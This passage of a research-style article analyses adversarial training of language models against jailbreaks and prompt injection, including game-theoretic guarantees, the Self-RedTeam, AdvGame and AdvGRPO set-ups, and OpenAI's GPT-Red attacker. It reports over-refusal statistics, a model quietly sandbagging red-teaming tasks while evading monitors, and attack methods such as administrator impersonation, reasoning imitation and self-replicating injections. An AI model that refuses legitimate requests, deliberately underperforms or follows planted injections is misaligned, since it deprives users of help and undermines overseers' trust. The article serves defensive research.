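The proof also has a more basic problem. To show that training keeps moving closer to an equilibrium, it uses an inequality that holds if each player's payoff is concave in its own strategy. The theorem is supposed to cover other payoffs too, but for those the paper justifies the inequality only between consecutive training steps, not between the current strategy and the equilibrium.

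One of the paper's own test games shows why this matters. The first player picks $x$ and the second picks $y$, both between −50 and 50, and the first player tries to minimize

$$f(x,y) = x^3 - 9x^2 - 2x^3y^2 .$$

Guo and colleagues give $(6,0)$ as the equilibrium and report that PATROL finds it. At that point $f$ is −108, but it falls to −147,500 if the first player switches to $x=-50$ while $y$ stays at 0. The point is therefore at best a local equilibrium, and it leaves the second player exposed to that switch.

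PATROL's results in the larger games suggest that it may still be a better training method than self-play. But without a valid guarantee, the case for its robustness is that the particular attackers Guo and colleagues trained failed. KataGo's defences passed the same kind of test before new attackers beat them.

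## Which game do language models play in training?

The rules of Go determine who wins, but developers who train a language model against an attacker have to write the rewards themselves, and the two sides' rewards may not sum to zero. If they don't, the favorable results for two-player zero-sum games may not apply. Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and AdvGRPO handle this differently. Each trains a chat model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get harmful answers that the model would normally refuse.

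### Three set-ups

In Self-RedTeam, first released in June 2025, one model plays both attacker and defender. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, give the model a harmful or benign "seed" request, which it rewrites as the attacker and then answers as the defender. In each role, the model reasons before it writes, and the other role doesn't see that reasoning. A separate classifier then judges whether the rewritten request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.

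AdvGame followed in December 2025 and uses two separate models. Its judge compares two outputs and picks the better one, because language models do this more reliably than they assign scores (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*).

AdvGRPO, from June 2026, also uses two models but freezes one while the other trains. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, train the attacker alone first, because a defender that starts against an untrained attacker wins too easily to learn much. They also trained attackers that hold multi-turn conversations, but the defenders they report on trained only against single-prompt attackers.

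| | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | AdvGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Shared by both roles | Separate | Separate |
| Defender's reward | Safe answers; refusing harmful requests and only those | Deflecting harmful requests, complying with benign ones | Safe answers to attacks, helpful answers to ordinary requests |
| Attacker's reward | The negative of the defender's, plus terms for format and for keeping the seed's intent | Compliance with harmful requests, deflection of benign ones | Harmful answers, plus a score for the quality of the attack prompt |
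| Updates | Both roles together | Both models at every step | Alternating, ten steps each |

### Why refusing everything must not win

A defender that meets only harmful requests has an easy way to win, which is to refuse everything. It is then perfectly safe and useless. Self-RedTeam's rewards show how benign requests remove this degenerate solution. Let $h$ be the reward for a harmless answer and $r$ the reward for refusing or complying when appropriate. The defender's total is then:

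| | Safe answer | Refusal | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | $h-r$ | $h+r$ | $-h-r$ |
| Benign request | $h+r$ | $h-r$ | $r-h$ |

Refusing a harmful request earns the defender the maximum reward. If half the requests are benign, a defender that refuses everything averages only $h$, while one that tells the two kinds apart averages $h+r$. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, so the attacker also wins by getting the defender to refuse a benign request. A further reward for keeping the seed's intent stops the attacker from turning every benign seed into a harmful request.

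Some developers leave benign requests out of training. *CHASE* (2026) does so because the original model already handles them well, which leaves almost nothing to learn from them. The reward is 0 for complying with a harmful request and at least 0.55 for any refusal, with a bonus for explaining the refusal and suggesting something safe. The original weights stay frozen while a small add-on learns to refuse. This may preserve helpfulness, but the reward doesn't discourage the model from refusing everything.

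Safety training risks over-refusal. Liu and colleagues tested another safety method, LLM-LAT, on Llama 3.1 8B, using harmless questions that sound dangerous. The model complied with 92% of them before the training and 0.4% afterwards. Paulus and colleagues measured 62% compliance for a released LAT model based on the older Llama 3, so the size of the effect varies a lot between versions.

Including benign requests in training doesn't always prevent over-refusal either. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama with Self-RedTeam but without private reasoning, its compliance with benign requests phrased like jailbreaks fell from 98% to 53%. Compliance was 85% with private reasoning and 94% with additional supervised training on ordinary conversations.

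### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every prompt. They assume that unsafe answers score −1, safe answers score at least 0 and plain refusals score exactly 0. The argument is short:

1. Suppose some prompt gets an unsafe answer. An attacker that always sends this prompt holds the defender to −1, so the defender's equilibrium payoff can't be higher than that.
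2. A defender that refuses everything never scores below 0.
3. The defender could therefore gain by switching to refusal, which means the pair was not at equilibrium.

The same argument works for the rewards in the table if $h$ is larger than $r$, because every refusal then scores above zero and every harmful answer scores below zero.

The proof assumes the defender always answers a given prompt the same way, but language models usually sample their answers. Suppose the attacker always sends request A. The defender refuses, which is its best response and is worth 0. If it received request B, the defender would give a harmful answer worth −1 half the time and a safe, useful answer worth 1 otherwise. The defender's average payoff on B is also 0, so the attacker gains nothing by switching to B. The defender gains nothing by changing its answers to B, because it never receives that request. These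 strategies are therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though the defender would answer B harmfully half the time.

Self-RedTeam's extra rewards cause another problem for the proof. Liu and colleagues treat these rewards as constraints on the two players, and one constraint forbids the defender from refusing benign requests. But the proof compares the defender with one that refuses every request, which violates that constraint. Repairing the proof requires assuming that some permitted defender is always safe.

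The theorem also relies on the classifier to determine what counts as safe and, as Liu and colleagues note, does not guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium. When one network plays both roles, finding even a local equilibrium is PPAD-hard in the worst case.

### The defender sees the prompt first

*MAGIC* (2026) uses a stricter solution concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. This rules out the bad equilibrium above, because the defender would have to give the useful, safe answer to B every time.

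The defender sees the prompt before it answers, so an equilibrium is in principle easy to find, even if the game is general-sum. It consists of the defender's best answer to each prompt and the attacker's best prompt given those answers. The PPAD-hardness of general-sum games comes from players having to choose without seeing each other's moves.

Training can't handle each prompt separately. There are too many prompts, and a single set of weights determines all the answers, so training on one kind of prompt can change the responses to another. The defender may also lack information it needs. Paulus and colleagues argue that AdvGame has a unique equilibrium, but their argument lets the defender's answer depend on the original seed and on whether it was harmful, while the real defender sees only the rewritten prompt. If a harmful seed and a benign one can lead to the same wording, no defender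 can respond correctly to both. Self-RedTeam avoids this conflict by labelling the rewritten prompt instead of the seed, but then it depends on the classifier to detect harmful requests that the rewriting has disguised.

A defender with limited capacity or hidden information, much like the defender in the email-and-web game, has to choose a policy that does reasonably well across many possible attacks. It then matters again whether the two sides' payoffs sum to zero.

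### How a helpfulness reward breaks the zero-sum property

Paulus and colleagues chose a general-sum game because, they argue, the attacker could succeed too easily if its reward were the negative of the defender's. It could simply make the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good deflection. A good deflection withholds harmful details but offers safe, related information. The defender would then learn little about real jailbreaks.

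AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender treats a harmful request as benign or a benign one as harmful. Suppose that, on a harmful seed, a deflection scores 1 for the defender only, a compliant answer scores 1 for the attacker only, and gibberish scores 0 for both. The two scores then add up to 1 in the first two cases but 0 in the third, so no fixed adjustment to them makes the game zero-sum.

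A reward for helpfulness can have the same effect. Suppose a defender can carefully check either requests presented as fiction or requests presented as research, but not both. A missed attack costs it 4 and gives the attacker 4. When it catches a research attack, it replies with safe background information and earns 2 for helpfulness, which the attacker's reward ignores. The defender's payoff comes first:

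| | Fiction attack | Research attack |
|---|---|---|
| Check fiction | 0, 0 | −4, 4 |
| Check research | −4, 4 | 2, 0 |

Without the bonus, this would be a zero-sum game, and the defender would check each kind half the time and lose at most 2 on average. With the bonus, the defender still checks each kind half the time in the only equilibrium, because that makes the attacker indifferent. The attacker now chooses fiction 60% of the time, and the defender's average payoff is −1.6. The defender isn't guaranteed this payoff, because an attacker that always used fiction would reduce it to −2.

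The defender's security strategy is to check fiction 60% of the time, which guarantees a combined score of −1.6 against either attack. This is no longer the same as the equilibrium strategy. It also allows more harm, because research attacks now get through 60% of the time and do an average of 2.4 units of damage, up from 2. A developer who adds helpfulness to the defender's reward should therefore decide whether to guard against the worst combined score or the worst harm.

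### Rewards that do no damage, and judges that do

However, an extra reward that depends only on one player's own choice leaves the game equivalent to a zero-sum one, as with entropy regularization. Self-RedTeam's reward for preserving the seed's intent is of this kind because the defender can't influence how the attacker rewrites the seed.

In AdvGRPO, the attacker also can't affect the defender's helpfulness reward, because the benign requests come straight from a dataset. On harmful requests, if the attacker scores $a$ for the answer it obtains, the defender scores $1-a$, so the total is always 1. The rewards therefore define an essentially zero-sum game. The training objective departs from this somewhat, because it also penalizes the defender for drifting from its original behaviour on the attacker's prompts and rescales rewards within each batch.

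A faulty judge can do more damage. If one judge scores both sides with opposite signs, the training game stays zero-sum however often the judge is wrong, but it may differ from the game defined by real harm. In the example, if the judge always missed harm in fictional answers, the defender would learn to check only research requests, even without the helpfulness bonus. It would score a perfect 0 in training but lose 4 every time it faced a real fiction attack. Measured by real harm, the game is general-sum, because the attacker maximizes the judge's score rather than the defender's actual loss. AdvGame also uses different judging instructions for the attacker and the defender, so errors on the two sides need not cancel.

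Liu and colleagues checked whether Self-RedTeam's safety gains came only from overfitting to the classifier that judged it in training. They trained one model with a different classifier, and its safety scores under the original one still improved. Fewer attacks succeeded after training when other judges scored them, too. These results make simple overfitting to one classifier unlikely, although several judges can make the same errors.

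### What lapses and what survives

If the game is truly general-sum, the zero-sum guarantees don't hold. An equilibrium strategy no longer protects the defender against every attacker, and the average strategies from low-regret training may not approach an equilibrium.

The defender's worst-case problem stays the same, because it depends only on the defender's reward and not on real attackers' goals. The bound for a defender that uses multiplicative weights still holds, with its error term $\delta$ for imperfect attackers, as long as each new attacker trains to maximize the defender's loss.

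AdvGame trains its attacker on a different objective, which gives it no incentive to look for prompts that produce gibberish, so $\delta$ may be large if the defender's loss includes that failure. Paulus and colleagues accept this gap to get a more useful attacker. Leaving gibberish out of the defender's loss would let the defender score well by answering harmful requests with gibberish.

### How well the defenders do

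All three groups trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters. The table gives each group's own results before and after training. Attack success rate here means the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful answer. WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests, HarmBench and WildGuardTest are broader safety tests, and DAN contains jailbreaks that people have shared online. The last column shows how often the model complies with benign requests that look like jailbreaks.

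| | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Benign compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 28% → 16% | 86% → 49% | 39% → 22% | 30% → 18% | 99% → 98% |
| AdvGame | 32% → 5% | 70% → 9% | 36% → 10% | 39% → 1% | 100% → 94% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 19% → 8% | 86% → 32% | 39% → 26% | 24% → 2% | 99% → 96% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 19% → 5% | 86% → 21% | 39% → 24% | 24% → 2% | 99% → 89% |

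The rows are not directly comparable, since they give different starting figures for the same model. The groups used different judges, which can change the conclusion. When Paulus and colleagues tested the released Self-RedTeam model with GPT-4o as the judge, they found no improvement on DAN.

The models mostly kept their general abilities. Self-RedTeam slightly raised this model's score for following instructions, but only with the additional supervised training. AdvGame raised the score on one test of open-ended answers from 55.5 to 61.3, and AdvGRPO's knowledge and reasoning scores barely changed.

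Llama 3.1 8B did worse in some respects. AdvGame cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 59% to 6%, but DAN attacks still succeeded 42% of the time, down from 49%. Compliance with benign requests that look like jailbreaks fell from 99% to 70%, which Paulus and colleagues blame on a weak attacker that produced too few convincing benign prompts.

Attackers that adapt to the defender are a harder test. Liu and colleagues used one that plans a conversation over several turns, and its success rate against Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 88% to 80% after training. Paulus and colleagues ran two methods in which a language model repeatedly refines its prompt. Training with AdvGame cut their success rates from 45% to 7% and from 49% to 10%. A third method, which uses the model's internals to search for unreadable strings, succeeded 62% of the time before training and 25% after, compared with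 23% against Self-RedTeam. AdvGame has no advantage over Self-RedTeam against this attack because it trains only against readable prompts.

### Does the game explain the gains?

The ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time, suggest that the live attacker is only part of the explanation. Paulus and colleagues replaced AdvGame's attacker with one that had learned the required output format but did not get better at attacking:

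| AdvGame on Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker does not improve | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The judge and the weight averaging mattered more than the attacker's learning. In the full system, each model generates training text using a moving average of its recent weights, which keeps either model from changing too sharply in response to the other's latest updates.

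Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks, giving both the additional supervised training. Training against a live attacker lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak for all five models they tested, by 4 to 19 percentage points. On DAN, four of the five models did very slightly worse with the live attacker. The seed requests used in training came from WildJailbreak, so the benefit was most consistent on prompts closely related to those in training.

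No experiment isolates the effect of using a general-sum game instead of a zero-sum one. AdvGame uses separate weights, and its rewards, judge and training method differ from Self-RedTeam's. It also used up to 768 GPU-hours per run, while Self-RedTeam typically used 8 to 16. AdvGame's better results therefore don't show that a general-sum game trains safer models.

How often training switches between the attacker and the defender seems to matter little. When Bullwinkel and colleagues switched after every step instead of every ten, average attack success rose by about one percentage point on HarmBench and WildJailbreak and by five on DAN. They ran each version three times, and these differences are within the variation between runs.

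### Attackers that repeat themselves

Training can also stall because the attacker keeps using the same tactic. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks embedded the request in a detailed scenario. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. But training the defender too doesn't always keep attacks varied. *DACE* (2026) describes attackers that settle on a few successful methods while defenders lose their resistance to earlier ones. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) studies this loss of variety in a system that rewards the attacker only for success.

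AdvGRPO's attackers almost always presented harmful requests as research for a thriller or crime novel. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried adding an entropy bonus on the attacker's word choices. The bonus varied the wording and surface details but not the underlying strategy, and it lowered the attacker's success rate from 84% to 73%. They suggest rewarding new strategies directly, as *DACE* does. *DACE* also trains the defender on stored attacks from earlier rounds. A diversity reward that depends only on the attacker's own prompts does not change the zero-sum part of the game.

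A repetitive attacker also makes it hard to tell when training has finished. Bullwinkel and colleagues stop when the attacker's reward levels off, because further training might overfit the defender to a narrow set of attacks. As in Go, such a plateau is weak evidence of safety. The researchers suspect that their defender remains weak on DAN because it trained against a narrow range of attacks.

The tests leave out important attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their defenders on standard sets of prompts but did not train new attackers against the finished models, although their own multi-turn attacker succeeded against GPT-4.1 on about 90% of requests. Paulus and colleagues did not test multi-turn conversations. Liu and colleagues tested unreadable strings, but only ones already developed against other models. None of the three groups tested prompt injection, in which the attacker plants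 instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else.

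## Does more compute close the gap? GPT-Red and prompt injection

Adversarial training trains a defender against particular attackers, so its value depends on how close those attackers come to the strongest possible one. In 2026 OpenAI tried to narrow this gap by training an attacker, GPT-Red, with about as much compute as one of its largest post-training runs (the training that turns a raw language model into a finished product). GPT-Red's attacks made the company's next model, GPT-5.6, much harder to hijack by prompt injection. But most of the evidence for this comes from tests in which GPT-Red was also the attacker, and OpenAI disclosed a new class of attack within three months of GPT-5.6's release.

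### Defences that failed against adapted attacks

The case for stronger attackers rests largely on evidence that weaker ones made defences look far more robust than they were. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had usually tested against a fixed set of known attacks or a generic attack program run on a small budget. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded in more than 90% of test cases against most of the defences.

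The automated attacks run in a loop. A program proposes prompts, scores them on the defended model, keeps the best and uses the scores to improve its next proposals. In one version, reinforcement learning trains a language model to write the prompts. In another, a language model mutates the most promising prompts, as in a genetic algorithm. More than 500 people also attacked defended models in an online competition.

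Two of the defences rely on careful prompt wording. Spotlighting marks the text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. As few as 1% of a standard set of attacks got past them, but more than 95% of adapted attacks did. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained on examples of injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, a filter that screens text for injections, did better than the other filters, but 71% of adapted attacks still got past it.

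Hiding the defence from the attacker helped only a little. The defence MELON reruns an agent with a harmless dummy request to see whether it still takes the same actions. If it does, those actions probably come from instructions in the material it read. An attacker that knew nothing about MELON got past it 76% of the time, compared with 95% for one that knew how it worked. Data Sentinel, a detector trained against attacks designed to evade it, failed in every case. Adversarial training is therefore not enough if the attacker used in training is weak.

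Human attackers can do better than adapted programs. On a selected subset of defences and scenarios, the genetic search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together broke every one. Nasr and colleagues conclude that failing to break a defence in a test doesn't prove it robust. They assumed an attacker with plenty of compute and did not measure how much it needed, so their results don't show how much harder each defence made an attack.

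They did see promise in adversarial training that keeps searching for new attacks throughout. In research on image classifiers, this had given real robustness to attacks of the same kind, while training on a fixed set of attacks had given little protection. GPT-Red, which Nasr also worked on, applies this idea to AI agents.

### The training loop

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes training on two kinds of prompt injection. An indirect injection reaches the agent through third-party material, such as a web page or an email. A direct injection comes in the user's own message and is meant to override instructions from the developer, who has higher authority.

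Each round of training has seven steps:

1. The training program picks a task, with its conversation and files, and one of several defender models.
2. It picks the place where the attacker may insert text, and a goal for the attack, such as making the defender leak simulated private data or delete files. It also tells the attacker what a real attacker might know, for example the user's latest message.
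3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the response and revises. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits a final version. The program discards the trial runs.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, and the attacker gets a reward of zero for them.
5. The program inserts the final attack into the defender's task and lets the defender carry on from there.
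6. It scores the attacker on whether the attack worked, and the defender on whether it completed the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The practice attempts in step 3 make a large difference. In a test with an untrained attacker, revising one attack repeatedly worked better than making the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of attempts.

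OpenAI built most of the tasks by taking ordinary exercises from its models' training, such as searching the web or fixing code, and letting the attacker interfere. A defender therefore practises resisting attacks across much of the work it will later do.

### What the attacker may edit

GPT-Red can change a single response from a tool, such as one search result, or a small set of unimportant files. It cannot change privileged material, such as a file of the user's standing instructions, or how the tools work. Some tasks also limit the attack's length or format. Without these rules, the attacker could win by changing things that no outsider controls, and the defender would learn little about real attacks.

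The rules also limit what a good result shows, because an attacker who controlled several web pages, or an email and a calendar entry that support each other, would be playing a larger game than the one GPT-Red trained on. But GPT-Red has advantages over most outside attackers. It can test drafts on the defender, and it sometimes sees everything the defender did in response, along with the probability the defender assigned to each word.

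### Rewards that don't sum to zero

The rewards are usually asymmetric. If the defender notices the injection but abandons the user's task, neither side earns a reward, so the game is general-sum, as in AdvGame.

Because of this, the defender can't win by stopping whenever something looks suspicious. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that training on these attacks did not affect GPT-5.6's normal capabilities or make it refuse legitimate requests.

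As with gibberish in AdvGame, however, the attacker isn't rewarded for finding text that merely makes the defender give up. A developer who also worries about sabotaged tasks would need to reward the attacker differently. For direct injections, Wallace and colleagues often used symmetric rewards, which avoid this problem.

### Trained attackers and many defenders

Wallace and colleagues ran smaller experiments on direct injections to find out whether the attacker needs to learn. They trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a frozen language model that wrote attacks without testing them, a frozen model that could test and revise its attacks, and a model that trained alongside the defender. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on tests it had not trained on.

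The attacker's success rate dropped each time the defender learned to stop a tactic, then recovered when the attacker found another. But the attacker was accumulating skill, rather than cycling endlessly as in the email-and-web game. Its later versions did better than its earlier ones against almost every version of the defender.

Training against a single defender often made the attacker settle on a narrow class of attacks, as happened with some of the smaller co-training systems. Training against a population of defenders with different strengths largely solved this. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen models, the attacks it found for one model often failed on the others, which suggests it had learned to target each model's weaknesses. The population plays a role similar to the strategy lists in double oracle, but the training loop does not solve for an equilibrium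 between the lists.

Variety may matter more than the sheer number of attacks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reports an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model on 560 tasks, then trained the model on the attacks that had worked:

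| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which an attack worked | 69% | 33% |
| Working attacks found | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Worst result after training, on new attacks | 19 of 40 tasks hijacked | 11 of 40 tasks hijacked |

PISmith was the stronger attacker, but training against it produced a weaker defender. The difference of eight tasks could be chance, and the original model was already weak on the 40 tasks used. But the researchers saw the same pattern in three of their four comparisons. They think both programs mostly reworded a few tricks. Their own system, PIPETTE, gives the attacker an extra reward for using a technique it has not used before. Attackers that revised their injections about 250 times still hijacked defenders trained this way on up to 10% of the 40 tasks.

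More compute therefore helps if the attacker uses it to find new techniques, but not if it produces thousands of copies of an old one. Wallace and colleagues do not compare GPT-Red with a version trained with much less compute, so it isn't clear how much of its strength comes from scale and how much from the varied tasks and defenders.

### How strong GPT-Red is

The final attacker started from the weights of GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's best model at the time. It trained against the company's earlier models up to and including GPT-5.5, and by the end of training it could break nearly all of them.

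OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on scenarios it had not seen in training, taken from a public competition held in late 2025. Against GPT-5.1, it found successful attacks in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human competitors. As an attacker, GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and did much better when it could test its drafts. GPT-Red's success rate kept rising with more computing time, so 84% is a lower bound on GPT-5.1's vulnerability.

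Nasr and colleagues found the opposite ranking nine months earlier, when people beat the best automated attack. The two tests are too different to compare directly. Wallace and colleagues also point out that people may still invent scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red would not generate.

GPT-Red also worked outside a test set, against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, taking orders and setting prices. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of the agent, then attacked the real one by posing as a trusted administrator. It got the agent to sell an expensive item for 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer that for 50 cents too, and to cancel another customer's order.

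### GPT-5.6's results

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to generate attacks for GPT-5.6's training. For the models that OpenAI releases, training therefore alternates between attacker and defender at roughly the pace of new releases. According to Wallace and colleagues, less powerful attackers had contributed to each model since GPT-5.2, which makes about five rounds. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one such early attacker, trained with reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in the company's browser agent.

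Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 against indirect injections in four ways:

| Test | Source of the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attacks | The more successful half of a set by GPT-Red; GPT-5.6 trained on the other half | GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test set |
| New tasks | GPT-Red, on datasets left out of training and on coding, a whole domain left out | Within the same range |
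| New exercise | GPT-Red, testing and revising attacks on GPT-5.6 in the competition's scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Older human attacks | People in the 2025 competition | GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, after a check found that the grader had wrongly counted one success |

GPT-5.6 improved on earlier models in every test and also did much better on direct injections. One class of attack imitates the defending model's private reasoning so that the model treats the attacker's text as its own. In one test set, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. Across a wider range of GPT-Red's direct injections, the flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on about 0.05%.

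The results are good evidence that the training generalizes. GPT-5.6 was trained on weaker attacks and resisted many stronger ones. It also became more robust at coding tasks, although its training included no attacks on them. Some of its apparent failures may be grader errors or ambiguous cases, which Wallace and colleagues say prevent any model from scoring 100% on some tests.

### Why these figures don't bound the worst case

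The same model fails on fewer than 4% of attacks in one test set and nearly half in another. The lower figure averages over all of GPT-Red's attempts, while the higher one comes from a set that OpenAI filled with attacks known to work well. Exploitability depends on the single best attack, which could be worse for the defender than anything in either set.

An average attack success rate can also greatly understate the risk, because it doesn't show how the failures are distributed. Suppose 4% of attempts succeed. If each attempt has an independent 4% chance, an attacker that makes 50 attempts succeeds at least once 87% of the time. If one scenario in 25 always fails and the others never do, repeating an attack in the same scenario doesn't help, but an attacker that can choose the scenario always succeeds.

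Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 fall between these extremes. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single injection attempt succeeded about 18% of the time without extra safeguards, according to the website superalign. Within 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success rose to nearly 80%, or above 50% with safeguards. If every attempt had an independent 18% chance, success within 200 attempts would have been practically certain, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others.

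GPT-Red could revise its attacks on GPT-5.6 within each attempt, but it also did not update its weights, and Wallace and colleagues do not report training a new attacker against the finished model. That kind of test exposed the weaknesses in the Go defences. People wrote the human attacks to beat older models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6 at all, so those attacks are a fixed test of the kind that Nasr and colleagues found misleading.

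OpenAI's tests were harsher than real use in one way, because they left out the safeguards that surround the model in its products. OpenAI also keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases, and training another would take a lot of compute. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and then used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model, whereas most of the Go attackers needed only a fraction of the defender's training compute. GPT-5.6 may therefore be too hard for many automated attackers to break even if serious weaknesses remain, though people who find attacks by hand don't need that compute.

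### Further tests of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) shows how quickly a fixed test stops being informative. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both resisted every known attack in a test of connectors, which link a model to services such as email. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 91% of stronger attacks that had largely the same format but targeted web search and other tools.

Larger models were not clearly safer. The cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra resisted 95% of those stronger attacks, and the smallest version, Luna, resisted 90%. But in an August update, average success rates for indirect attacks were 3.8% against Sol, 3.3% against Terra and 2.9% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The article notes that these figures are not the probability of a real breach, which also depends on the agent's permissions, and that independent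 tests were still needed.

Gains against injections didn't carry over to jailbreaks. On OpenAI's test of multi-turn jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations, which may explain the difference. OpenAI separately used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks, prompts that work on many harmful requests. That is about 13 times as many as it took to train the cyclic Go attacker, and on faster chips, but a search of any size can miss some jailbreaks.

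In September, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found prompt injections that copy themselves. Cross (2026) explains in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that simulated agents copied the planted text into their own emails and files, where other agents could read it, much as a computer worm spreads. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations and plans to train future models against such attacks. The discovery supports using a strong automated attacker, which found the problem before any known criminal did. It also shows that the set of attacks available for training GPT-5.6 was incomplete.

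### Later models and other laboratories

Results for the next generation are mixed. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a summary by the German IT company ctsd, gives failure rates on indirect injections of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, and 4.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Both models are newer than GPT-5.6 Sol but have higher failure rates, possibly because the tests were harder. In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026). About one indirect injection in 35 therefore still worked. The indirect rate matters more for agents, because they spend much of their time reading other people's material.

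OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer interactions. It tested this with its newest automated attackers and with internal and external testers.

Results for Anthropic's models also depend heavily on the setting. Claude Opus 4.6, which often failed when it operated a computer through the screen, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to superalign. Willison (2026) describes an informal public challenge in which people emailed an assistant running on the same model and tried to make it reveal a secret. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts. The assistant had explicit instructions never to reveal secrets or run commands because of an email, and the challenge tested only one agent with one secret. It shows that attacks on a well-configured agent can be hard for the public to find, but it doesn't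 provide a worst-case bound.

In an outside test of a different safeguard, SecureBio (2026) examined whether GPT-6.2 Astra would help people evade biosecurity screening (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*). With the external filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused, unlike earlier models. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request, as the versions with full safeguards had done throughout. The test covered misuse rather than prompt injection, but in either case developers can't assume that a new model keeps its predecessor's defences.

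Future attackers may also hold back effort, a problem that more compute does not fix. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that GPT-6 Astra quietly underperformed on safety research tasks, including red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. If a developer built its next attacker from such a model, a low attack success rate could reflect the attacker's lack of effort rather than the defender's strength.
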